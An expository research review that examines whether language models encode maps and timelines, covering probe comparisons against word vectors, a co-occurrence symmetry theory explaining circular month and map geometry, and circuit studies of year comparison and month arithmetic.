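After Gurnee and Tegmark published their maps in October 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, pointed to the older work and argued that correlating cities' positions with what people write about them is no substitute for a map. The language-processing researcher Sebastian Ruder, in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, found the result unsurprising for the same reason and recommended using earlier models as baselines. Gurnee and Tegmark had cited this literature themselves. They answered that most of it covered a few hundred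 well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, and that the largest model Liétard and colleagues tested had only 345 million parameters.

### Swapping the activations for word vectors

Elan Barenholtz ran the missing comparison in *World Properties without World Models* (2026). Barenholtz took the world places and historical figures from Gurnee and Tegmark's data, kept their split into training and test items, and fitted the same kind of ridge probe, but replaced the activations with static word vectors. The input for each name was the average of its words' vectors from one of three widely used sets, GloVe, Word2Vec or fastText.

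These averages gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death, or about half the variance. The vectors have 300 entries and do not take context into account. Garg's spelling probes did at least as well, but they had far more inputs because they used a count for every short run of letters.

The averages are a crude way to represent a name. St. Peter's Basilica becomes the average of "St.", "Peter's" and "Basilica", with nothing to connect it to Rome, and "Georgia" has one vector for both the US state and the country. Barenholtz therefore tried a second kind of static vector, from the Wikipedia2Vec toolkit, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector. These entity vectors still don't change with context, but the basilica's vector reflects what people write about that building.

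Barenholtz also extracted activations from Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B. The resulting Llama-2 scores were within about 0.01 of the published ones. The table compares all of these on the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have an entity vector.

| Input to the probe | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error, places | $R^2$, year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
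| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

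For year of death, the entity vectors do better than Pythia, and their $R^2$ is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. For places, their $R^2$ matches Pythia's and is about 0.11 lower than Llama-2's.

The entity vectors match Pythia on $R^2$ but not on median error, where Pythia's figure for places is half theirs. $R^2$ is based on squared errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can outweigh many good predictions, whereas the median doesn't depend on how large the worst errors are. Pythia evidently puts most places much closer to their true positions than the entity vectors do, and a minority further away. Llama-2 does better on both measures, and its median error is less than a third of the entity vectors'.

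Averaging the vectors each model starts with, before any layer has processed them, gives an $R^2$ of only 0.52 to 0.60, about the same as ordinary word vectors. Most of the gain must therefore come from the transformer's layers.

To see what information a probe on word vectors could use, Barenholtz checked which words have GloVe vectors most similar to those of place names in each direction. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", names of western places to American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue", and names of southern places to "mozambican" and "dengue". Similarity to a single word correlates with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of these words gives a coordinate. A regression could combine many such hints to get the continent right, and often the region, without the vectors containing anything one would call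 a map.

### Putting every place at the centre of its country

Barenholtz next measured how high a predictor could score on these places using only the country. For each test place, the predictor looks up the true country and outputs the average coordinates of that country's places in the training data.

The result is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Barenholtz calls this predictor an oracle because it is given the correct country, which a language model has to infer from the name. The predictor has no information about positions within a country, yet it scores higher than every representation in the experiment and higher than Gurnee and Tegmark's probe on the 70B model. This is because differences between countries account for 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude in this list.

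So a probe that only adds up information about countries, as Gurnee and Tegmark worried theirs might, could have scored higher than theirs did. Any other kind of knowledge can add very little to $R^2$.

Barenholtz also applied this to Llama-2 directly, replacing the probe's prediction for each test place with the average prediction for all test places in the same true country. This removed any order the probe had found within countries, but it also corrected places the probe had put in the wrong country. $R^2$ rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so the corrections raised it more than the loss of order lowered it.

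The oracle for historical figures, which knows only the century of death, scores 1.00 to two decimal places. This is less damaging than it sounds. Death years spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, while the whole list has one of roughly 450, so knowing the century removes nearly all the variance by simple arithmetic:

$$1 - \frac{29^2}{450^2} \approx 0.996 .$$

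A century is already a date, accurate to within about 50 years, whereas a country's name doesn't give its latitude. A model that put people in the right century and the centuries in the right order would have a coarse timeline. The open question for dates is whether the model or the probe puts the centuries in order.

### Order within a country

If the probes have found a map, they should also order places correctly within a country. Barenholtz tested this by subtracting each country's average from both the true and the predicted positions and correlating what was left. For latitude, the correlation was 0.35 with Llama-2-7B, 0.20 with Pythia and only 0.06 with GloVe. For longitude, all three did worse, at 0.23, 0.12 and 0.05. None of the inputs ordered historical figures well within a century, and the best result on the full test set was 0.12.

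At the scale of a continent, Llama-2 has a correlation of 0.80 for latitude, against 0.33 for GloVe. The country oracle gets 0.92 on the same measure, so knowing the country would be enough to produce Llama-2's result too.

Newer models show a similar drop in accuracy from country to city. In one task in *GPSBench* (2026), models identified places from their coordinates, naming the right country 59 to 97% of the time and the exact city 1 to 23% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at the top of both ranges, with 96.8% of countries and 23.0% of cities. This drop is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model whose estimate of a location was off by 30 kilometres would usually get the country right but could easily name the wrong town. Decoupes and Guille's best model also located French towns too accurately to have been placing them all at the centre of France.

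In a two-stage experiment, Barenholtz also found evidence that a standard probe understates what Llama-2 encodes within countries. The first stage measured how much the activations share with word vectors. Barenholtz fitted a linear map from word vectors to activations and subtracted the map's predictions from the activations. This removed a third or less of their variance, but for Llama-2, a new probe's $R^2$ on coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions made almost no difference.

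So most of what the probe uses is also in the word vectors. The shared information could be just the country. In the second stage, Barenholtz subtracted from the activations everything that could be linearly predicted from the country alone, and trained another probe on the remainder. This probe's $R^2$ was about 0.01, but it ordered places within their countries far better than the probe on the full activations, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

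These two numbers are consistent. A correlation of 0.55 explains about 30% of the variance within countries, and 30% of the 4% that lies within countries is roughly 0.01 of the total. The improvement also makes sense, because an ordinary probe reduces its error almost entirely by separating countries, and the weights that do this well may scatter places within each one. Once country differences are removed, a linear probe can fit only the differences within countries.

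Word vectors account for some, but not most, of this remaining order. When Barenholtz removed what the activations share with word vectors beyond the country, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing random directions instead left them at 0.54 and 0.52.

This is the best evidence in the paper that Llama-2 encodes more than a list of countries. It doesn't show a continuous map, because the probe could be relying on regions within countries. The correlation pools places from all countries, and the places furthest from their national average are mostly in very large countries, such as the United States and Russia. If the activations have a direction for each US state, as Modell's results suggest for at least some states, a probe can add up those directions just as it can add up directions for countries.

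### Leaving out a whole continent

Barenholtz then removed one continent at a time from the probe's training data and used the probe to predict the positions of places on that continent. Over the five continents together, every input gave worse predictions than guessing the average position every time. The $R^2$ for latitude and longitude was −0.22 and −0.64 with Llama-2, −0.40 and −0.94 with Word2Vec, and −0.03 and −0.68 with the entity vectors. With a random split, the Llama-2 probe had an $R^2$ of 0.89 for both.

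With Oceania left out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 148°. An error of that size would move Sydney from 151° east to about 3° east, roughly the longitude of Paris. The probe may have relied on whatever Australian places have in common with British ones. For Asia, the median error in latitude was only 6.5°, compared with 3° for all places under a random split.

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark got a much more favourable result when they left out single countries, with errors well below those of random guessing. The two results don't conflict, because leaving out only Ireland keeps its neighbours in the training data, while leaving out all of Europe removes them too. The Americas lie west of almost everything else in the data, so when they are left out, the probe has to predict longitudes far outside the range it was trained on.

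The scoring differs too. Under Gurnee and Tegmark's proximity error, a prediction could be 1,000 kilometres off and still score well if few other places were predicted to be nearer the true position. $R^2$ penalises the distance itself, which their probes had mostly got wrong for held-out countries.

The two tests suggest that nearby countries share features in Llama-2's activations, but that there is no single straight scale of latitude or longitude that a linear probe can extend across the whole world. The model could still store a map in a different form. Ernest Davis, whom Marcus quotes, noticed that the probes treat longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees whose ends never meet. If a model stored positions on something closer to a globe, a linear probe trained on one side could be badly wrong on the other.

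The results were better for dates. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and left one period at a time out of the probe's training data. In this test the language models did outperform the static vectors, with an $R^2$ of 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, compared with −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for the entity vectors. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, the median error was 97 years for Llama-2 and 183 for GloVe when that period was left out. Llama-2's errors were much larger for the earliest and latest periods, at 509 and 337 years, because the probe had to extrapolate. An $R^2$ of 0.19 is low, but it is some evidence that Llama-2 has an ordering of periods that simple word associations lack.

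### How far the argument goes

Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding, even for items left out of the probe's training data, isn't enough to distinguish a model of the world from associations between words, but does not conclude that language models lack a map or a timeline. Llama-2's advantage might come from a more refined version of those associations or from something different in kind, and Barenholtz says the comparisons can't fully separate the two.

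The entity vectors are a generous baseline because each is already tied to a specific place or person, whereas Llama-2 has to work out from a name such as "Georgia" which place is meant. They also come from Wikipedia, which was the source of the list of places. Only 89% of the places and 63% of the figures have an entity vector, and those items are easier for every method. Llama-2's $R^2$ on coordinates, for example, is about 0.9 for places with an entity vector and 0.7 for those without. Barenholtz therefore treats the entity vectors as proof that fixed associations can be enough for most of the probe's performance, not as a fair comparison with the transformer. The word averages, by contrast, probably understate what associations between words can support, since they ignore word order.

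The largest transformer in the comparison is Llama-2-7B, from 2023. Barenholtz acknowledges that much larger models may do better on held-out continents and periods. Gurnee and Tegmark's results only mildly support this, since their 70B model did barely better than the 7B model on held-out countries.

Researchers also disagree about what finding geography in word vectors implies. Marcus took it as a reason to be unimpressed with language models, while psychologists have drawn a more positive conclusion from much the same fact. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) argues that forming a geographical map doesn't strictly require spatial computation or a dedicated spatial memory. On that view, a static vector that places Cork in the right part of Europe contains a rough map too, and the comparison shows that maps are easy to learn from text. Both sides can accept all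 of Barenholtz's numbers, but they differ over whether "map" should mean any arrangement that matches the world or only one that a system can use to work out things it has not read.

Only a different kind of test can settle the second meaning. Barenholtz suggests using items whose described location or date conflicts with the one their names imply. For example, after a sentence about the hamlet of Moscow in Ayrshire, a model that keeps track of position should encode Scotland. Davis proposed testing whether the model uses the positions that the probe finds. In Gurnee and Tegmark's picture, the probe places some North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. Davis suggested asking the model how far one of those cities is from a city that the probe places correctly, and was very confident that the answer wouldn't reflect the misplaced position. If the model gives the true distance, it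 isn't getting it from the probe's map.

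## Why months form a circle and states form a map

Barenholtz's comparison shows that fixed word vectors hold a rough map and a rough timeline, but it doesn't explain why counting which words occur near each other should produce either. Dhruva Karkada, Daniel Korchinski and three co-authors offer a mathematical explanation in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). They aim to explain three findings about language models' activations: the twelve months lie in order around a circle, historical years lie along a rippled curve whose ends don't meet, and linear probes can read the coordinates of places.

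The researchers trace all three to one regularity in text. How often two months, years or places appear near each other, relative to how common each word is, depends mainly on how far apart they are in time or space. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both words by the same amount along the calendar or across the map leaves the rate unchanged. For example, January and February should appear near each other about as often as August and September, after adjusting for how common each word is.

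### From word counts to vectors

The theory starts with a table that has a row and a column for every word. Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$ in a body of text, and $P_{ij}$ the probability of finding $i$ and $j$ close together, which here means within 16 words, with nearer pairs counting for more. If words fell at random, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The entry in the table measures the departure from this:

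$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} .$$

A pair that occurs together exactly as often as expected by chance gets 0, one that occurs together three times as often gets 1, and one that never occurs together gets −2. The entries stay close to $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, a common measure of association called pointwise mutual information, but unlike the logarithm they can't go to minus infinity.

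A table for 25,000 words has 625 million entries, far more than a few hundred numbers per word can reproduce. What the word vectors keep depends on the table's eigenmodes. An eigenmode is a pattern of scores $\phi$, one score per word, with a special property. Replace each word's score with the sum of all the words' scores, weighted by their co-occurrence with that word, and the same pattern comes back multiplied by a single number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. The vector for word $i$ is then

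$$w_i = \left(\sqrt{|\lambda_1|}\,\phi_1(i),\ \sqrt{|\lambda_2|}\,\phi_2(i),\ \dots\right),$$

starting with the mode that has the largest eigenvalue and stopping when the vector is full.

In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) proved this formula for a close relative of Word2Vec, because the original is too hard to solve. They replaced Word2Vec's loss with a fourth-order approximation, used one set of vectors where Word2Vec has two, and chose a convenient weighting of the word pairs. Under those conditions, the model learns the modes one at a time, largest first, if its vectors start very small. With an arbitrary weighting, no one knows which modes the vectors end up with. When trained on Wikipedia, the simplified model still learned much the same features as Word2Vec and scored similarly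 on standard tests.

### Four seasons by hand

Four words are enough to show how a circle comes out of such a table. This is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose each season has a normalised co-occurrence of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons on either side and 0.2 with the opposite season. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

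Translation symmetry among the months means that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front.

Now try the scores $(1, 0, -1, 0)$, which set winter against summer. Winter's new score is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, spring's is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, summer's is $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$ and autumn's is 0. The pattern has come back multiplied by 0.8, so it is an eigenmode. The full set is:

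| Winter, spring, summer, autumn | Eigenvalue | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | the same for every season |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.8 | winter against summer |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0.8 | spring against autumn |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.2 | winter and summer against spring and autumn |

The first mode gives every season the same number, so it doesn't distinguish them. Centring, or subtracting the average of the four vectors, removes this mode, and the two modes with an eigenvalue of 0.8 now come first. Scaling each to length one and multiplying by $\sqrt{0.8}$ puts winter at $(0.63, 0)$, spring at $(0, 0.63)$, summer at $(-0.63, 0)$ and autumn at $(0, -0.63)$. These positions, computed only from which seasons appear together, are the corners of a square on a circle, in calendar order.

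The two eigenvalues are equal because a calendar has no privileged starting point, so a pattern that peaks in winter has the same eigenvalue as the same pattern moved to spring. The circle also has no fixed orientation, since any rotated pair of patterns would fit equally well.

The fourth mode adds a third coordinate, which is +0.22 for winter and summer and −0.22 for spring and autumn. This bends the square into a saddle. Researchers have found the same shape for the months in language models and call it a Pringle, after the crisp.

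How often a season's name occurs near itself hardly matters. Raising every 1 in the table to 1.5 would add 0.5 to all four eigenvalues without changing their order. This helps the theory, because in the real data on months, only each month's co-occurrence with itself clearly departs from the theory's curve.

### Months, years and states

For the twelve months, the modes are pairs of cosine and sine waves over the year. The first pair has one cycle per year, the second has two, and so on. The leading pair places month $m$ at an angle of $30m$ degrees on a circle.

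Slow waves have the largest eigenvalues because of how the weighted sum works. In a slow wave, the months near April have scores close to April's own, so they add up. In a fast wave, the scores of nearby months have opposite signs and mostly cancel. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found that in Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls off roughly as $e^{-\Delta/\sigma}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between two dates and they fit $\sigma$ to the counts. For months they add up the gaps in both directions, since "January" near "April" can mean the January before or the one after. If the coordinate $x$ runs from −1 to 1, a wave such as $\sin kx$ has in the limit of many closely spaced words an eigenvalue proportional to

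$$\lambda(k) = \frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k^2},$$

which shrinks steadily as the waves get faster. For a cycle, $k$ can only be $\pi$, $2\pi$, $3\pi$ and so on, because the wave has to join up with itself.

In a test on 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, the months formed the predicted circle, except for "May", which is also a common verb. Its vector is out of place, and the principal components were computed without it.

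Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, found the same regularity in a much smaller sample of 17 million words, after separating the month of May from the verb "may". The number of months between two months explained 87% of the variance in their co-occurrence. Neighbouring months were a median of 31° apart on the circle, against a predicted 30°. Over the first four components, the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the names of the months. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, also found that the correlations between months are cyclic. All three samples come from Wikipedia, although Prieto and colleagues repeated their main results on text from the wider web.

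Historical years don't wrap round, because 2020 isn't especially related to 1700, so the waves needn't fit a whole number of cycles. The slowest wave completes between half a cycle and a full cycle over the whole period, with early and late years on opposite sides of zero. The next wave has both ends of the period on one side and the middle years on the other. Plotting these two waves against each other gives an open horseshoe, and the faster waves add the ripples.

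The Wikipedia vectors for 1700 to 2020 follow this curve closely, apart from kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that they appear alongside an unusual mix of words. In terms of the theory, this slightly breaks the symmetry between years, since a war year such as 1916 is not interchangeable with the others.

US states are harder because they don't sit on a regular grid, so no simple formula gives the modes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues instead built an artificial table for the 48 contiguous states, in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the centres of two states, and computed its modes numerically. The leading modes vary slowly across the country, and later ones rise and fall more often. The researchers mapped each mode by colouring states according to their scores, and found that these maps agreed well with the principal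 components of the Wikipedia vectors and of two Google models: EmbeddingGemma, which turns a whole sentence into one vector, and Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary language model with two billion parameters.

The evidence is weaker for states than for months and years, where the researchers plotted co-occurrence against the gap in time and showed that it follows the assumed curve. For states, they chose the two numbers in the artificial table by eye and compared the resulting maps by eye. The prompt they gave both Google models also began "The location of the US state", which could have emphasized location. In Gemma, they set aside the first component because it mostly separated states whose names take two tokens, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

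Regional groups could produce similar maps. If states appeared mainly alongside others in the same region, regardless of distance, the leading modes would still separate one broad region from another. The comparison therefore can't show whether the model encodes a state's position on a continuous map or its membership of a group. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes had the same limitation. Modell's finding that many of the most predictable functions of position in Llama-2 each pick out a single state suggests that something besides smooth distance shapes the representation.

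### Reading a coordinate from waves

A linear probe can only multiply each component by a weight and add up the results. It may seem odd that this recovers a year from components that go up and down, but waves can add up to a straight line. Between −1 and 1,

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \frac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi x + \frac{1}{3}\sin 3\pi x - \dots\right).$$

The components of the word vectors are waves like these, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, so a probe can approximate $x$ just by weighting them correctly. The first sine explains 61% of the variance in $x$, the first two explain 76%, and the first ten explain 94%.

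Karkada's team turned this into a general limit on the error. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the share of the variance that the best probe leaves unexplained (that is, $1 - R^2$) when it can use only the first $r$ principal components. For a large number of evenly spaced words on a cycle,

$$\varepsilon^2 \le \frac{12}{\pi^2 (r-1)},$$

so doubling the number of components roughly halves the limit. In two dimensions the limit falls only as $1/\sqrt{r}$, and halving it takes about four times as many components. The reason is that latitude can be read only from waves that run exactly north to south. Most of the waves one adds run east to west or at an angle, and they don't help.

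This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a few principal components give the rough order but accurate values take many more.

To test the predicted rate, the researchers used the Wikipedia vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. They trained a probe on 60 randomly chosen years, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times for each number of components. The error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the test years peaked sharply at 60 components, where a probe can fit all 60 training years exactly but predict the years between them badly. A ridge penalty removed the peak. The proof covers only continua that wrap round, which years do not, so it only suggests how the error should behave for years.

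The limit also concerns words that the probe was fitted to, which are spread over the whole range. A sum of waves fitted to one stretch of a line can take almost any value outside that stretch. This may partly explain why probes failed so badly in Barenholtz's test when a whole continent was missing from the training data, even if the underlying components do vary smoothly with position.

### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

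The circle can form without information about how often the months appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues set the entry for every pair of months in their Wikipedia table to zero, as if "January" appeared near "February" no more often than chance, and computed vectors of 1,000 numbers from the altered table. The months still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products between their vectors also came close to the original co-occurrences, which were no longer in the table. As before, the researchers left "May" out when computing the components.

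The paper describes the test as removing all sentences that mention two months together, but editing the table is a milder change. Deleting the sentences would also have removed some evidence linking each month to other words, and it would have made month pairs less common than chance predicts, rather than equally common.

The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. "January" and "December" therefore occur near similar words even if they never occur near each other, so vectors that reproduce how often each occurs near words like "ski" have to be similar. This works only because each vector is much shorter than a row of the table. With 25,000 numbers per word, the vectors could reproduce the erased entries as well, and the circle could vanish.

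A smaller experiment supports this. When the researchers kept only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the month pairs set to zero, the months came out in the right order, but not when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. A hundred seasonal words gave a very good reconstruction. Adding randomly chosen words also reduced the error, but more slowly.

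They found the seasonal words by looking for vectors that line up with those of the months in a once-a-year pattern, so the selection already used the calendar. The result shows that these words carry enough information to order the months, but it doesn't show that a model would find them unaided. The main experiment, which used the full vocabulary, doesn't have this weakness.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues then wrote down a model in which the symmetry no longer has to be assumed. The time of year, $t$, is a latent variable, meaning one that doesn't appear in the text but influences which words do. Each word $i$ has a favourite time of year $t_i$, and its probability rises and falls around it:

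$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl[1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr].$$

The function $g$ is highest at zero, falls towards the opposite time of year, and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently of each other once the season is given, averaging over a year of length $T$ gives

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\bigl[1 + K(t_i - t_j)\bigr], $$

where $K(\Delta)$ is the value of $g$ at one time of year multiplied by its value a time $\Delta$ later, averaged over the whole year. Co-occurrence now depends only on the gap between the two words' seasons. For example, if $g(u) = 0.8\cos(2\pi u/T)$, then $K(\Delta) = 0.32\cos(2\pi\Delta/T)$. Two midwinter words would occur together 32% more often than chance, and a midwinter and a midsummer word 32% less often.

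The model also explains why deleting the month pairs has so little effect. Each additional seasonal word adds to the weighted sums, so the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of such words. The month pairs fill only 144 entries, each between −2 and 2, so erasing them can't move any eigenvalue by more than 24, however large the vocabulary is. With enough seasonal words, the leading waves barely change. The researchers also worked out a version in which words have yes-or-no attributes, such as singular or plural, and the seasonal waves remained separate from those attributes.

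They suggest that a similar argument applies to geography, but the deletion experiment covers only months. For places, regional words like those Barenholtz found, such as "dengue" for the south, would play the role that "ski" plays for months. If so, a model could place two towns near each other without having read a sentence that mentions both.

### From word vectors to language models

The proofs here cover only word vectors, and real text only partly meets their assumptions. The simplest version of the theory requires a table with no negative eigenvalues. In the table for Wikipedia, about half are negative. A weaker assumption allows for this, but the main predictions use the simpler one. As a result, the theory usually predicts the relative sizes of the waves correctly but gets their absolute size wrong.

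They computed the vectors for these tests directly from the table's modes, as Storan and colleagues did, instead of training Word2Vec. The close match with theory therefore shows mainly that the counts are symmetric enough for the waves to appear. The claim that ordinary training finds the same modes rests on the earlier work by Karkada, Simon and colleagues.

There is no proof that training a large language model to predict the next token must produce the modes of a table of word pairs. The researchers instead point to a resemblance. In Gemma 2 2B, the months form a circle and the years an open, rippled curve, much like the predicted shapes. The researchers also cite studies in which language models learned pairwise correlations before more complicated patterns, which makes it plausible that later learning builds on this geometry. Storan and colleagues have extended the theory to other symmetries,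 including those of a sphere, and they say that applying it to activations "rests on an empirical premise".

Some of the patterns in Gemma come from how it splits text into tokens, not from seasons or history. The model splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 end in the same tokens and have similar activations. Under the theory, years a century apart should have little in common.

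Whether the months form a circle can also depend on how much room a network has to represent words. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage, and then to rebuild the list. When the compressed version had 1,000 numbers, the months formed a circle, and "Christmas" lined up with the months it occurs near, because the network was using "December" as evidence for "Christmas". With more room, the network gave each month a direction at right angles to the others, and the circle disappeared. Gemma 2 2B is short of room too, with 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary and only 2,304 numbers in each activation, but an experiment on such a simple network can't show that this is why Gemma's months form a circle.

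### Context, hierarchy and use

Unlike a language model, a static vector has to average over all the meanings of a word. The clearest example is "May". When Gemma received only the names of the months, "May" stayed out of place through all the layers. When the prompt began "The month of the year is", the distortion faded from layer to layer and the arrangement of the months became increasingly circular. The theory does not explain how the layers do this. This gap is serious for places because the transformer's layers supplied most of the gain over ordinary word vectors in Barenholtz's comparison.

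The theory also treats months, years and places as points on a line, a circle or a plane, but many concepts form a hierarchy. Two of the five researchers, Nava and Wyart (2026), have since studied this case in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, and found that co-occurrence again declines roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the tree. They proved that, given this decline, the first mode mainly reflects how general a word is, and the next ones split the tree from coarse to fine. In a small tree of living things, one mode separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Word vectors showed this pattern, and so did the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens. Nava and Wyart left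 out words with more than one meaning, so their work doesn't account for context either.

Places have both kinds of structure. Cork is a certain distance from Paris, and it is also in Ireland, which is in Europe. If both kinds affect which names occur together, the leading components for world cities should be a mixture of smooth waves and splits between groups. That would be consistent with probes that identify a place's country easily but order places within the country poorly. This prediction is an inference from the two theories, and neither paper tested it.

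Co-occurrence statistics can explain why a map is present without showing that the model uses it. A map can also form because a task requires one. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the compass direction between pairs of the 1,000 largest US cities, for instance that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once, so the network had no co-occurrence pattern to copy. It still learned coordinates, and a linear probe recovered the positions of cities left out of the probe's training data with an $R^2$ of 0.98. When the researchers kept only the activation directions that carry the coordinates and replaced the others, over 90% of them all, with their averages, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. When they removed the coordinate directions instead, accuracy fell to 22%, about what guessing among four quadrants would give.

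A language model's map could come from co-occurrences in its training text, from having to answer questions about direction and distance, or from both. Interventions like these on a full-sized model are better evidence of whether it uses the map than the map's shape is, and calculations with months are the best place to try them.

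## Calculating with months, years and dates

Answering a calendar question takes a short calculation, and researchers can intervene partway through it to see what changes. The earliest detailed study examined how models pick a later year, and most work since has focused on adding months and days.

### Picking a later year

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, continues sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 splits these years into two-digit tokens, so the next token completes the end year and should be above 32. Across 10,000 sentences with different nouns and years, the total probability the model gave to later years was on average 81.7 percentage points higher than the total it gave to all other years.

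The researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can do the task alone. They used path patching, which changes the input one component receives along one route through the network and leaves the other routes unchanged. They took the changed input from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. A component that normally favours years after 1732 then favours years after 1701, so the model can output 1715 as an end year.

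In the circuit they found, attention heads in the middle layers carry "32" from the start year to the last token, and the MLPs in the last four layers use it to raise the probability of later years. No single neuron in the MLP they examined most closely can do this, but the summed outputs of the ten most important ones roughly can. The gap was still 72.7 points when only the circuit received the true start year, but it was −36.6 points when everything except the circuit received it, which means the model gave impossible end years more probability than possible ones.

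The activations entering these MLPs lay along a curve in order of start year when plotted on the two largest principal components. But deleting those two components hardly affected GPT-2's answers. Removing all the information about the start year that a linear probe could read from the attention heads' output only reduced the gap from 81.7 to 64.7 points.

The circuit also activates on prompts where it produces wrong answers. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 still predicts years later than 1732, using the same components. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and a general method for computing "greater than".

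### Moving a month around its circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case that a model uses a circular representation. They argued against the view that models represent everything along single directions. They looked for features that need at least two dimensions, meaning that no rotation splits them into parts that are independent or that never occur together. By this definition, a circle of months is one feature, while latitude and longitude could count as two.

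A sparse autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many features that point in neighbouring directions. The researchers therefore grouped features by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2 small they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B they inspected about 2,000 groups and found circles for weekdays and months, but no other obvious examples.

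They then gave the models prompts such as "Four months from January is", covering every month and every interval from 1 to 12 months. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the 144 prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125. GPT-2 also represents the months in a circle but answered only 10 correctly, so having the circle is not enough to calculate with months.

In their main experiment, Engels and colleagues edited the circle of months in Llama and Mistral. They trained a probe on only the five largest principal components to find the plane in which the months form a circle. Suppose the prompt asks which month comes five months after November, so the correct answer is April. At the month's token, they replaced November's position in that plane with another month's, such as March's, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. If the model reads the month from this plane,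 it should now answer August.

In the early layers this worked nearly as well as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the month to the last token. The researchers also tried positions inside and outside the circle and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

This is good evidence that the model reads the month in the question from this plane, but weaker evidence that it calculates with the circle, because twelve points in a plane can serve as labels in any arrangement. Showing that the arrangement matters requires looking at how the model does the addition.

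A circle would make the addition easy. Give each month 30 degrees, so that January is at 30° and November at 330°. Five months are 150°, the sum is 480°, and taking away a full turn leaves 120°, which is April. A network can add two angles $a$ and $b$ by multiplying their coordinates:

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b .$$

Small networks trained only on clock arithmetic have learned methods of this kind. Engels and colleagues suggested that language models might do the same in their later layers. Their evidence came from layer 25 of Mistral. They took the activations at the last token, subtracted everything a regression could attribute to the starting day or the interval, and found that the remainder formed a clear circle of answers. They did not test this idea by intervening on the addition itself.

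### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B adds. In their account, the model finds the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

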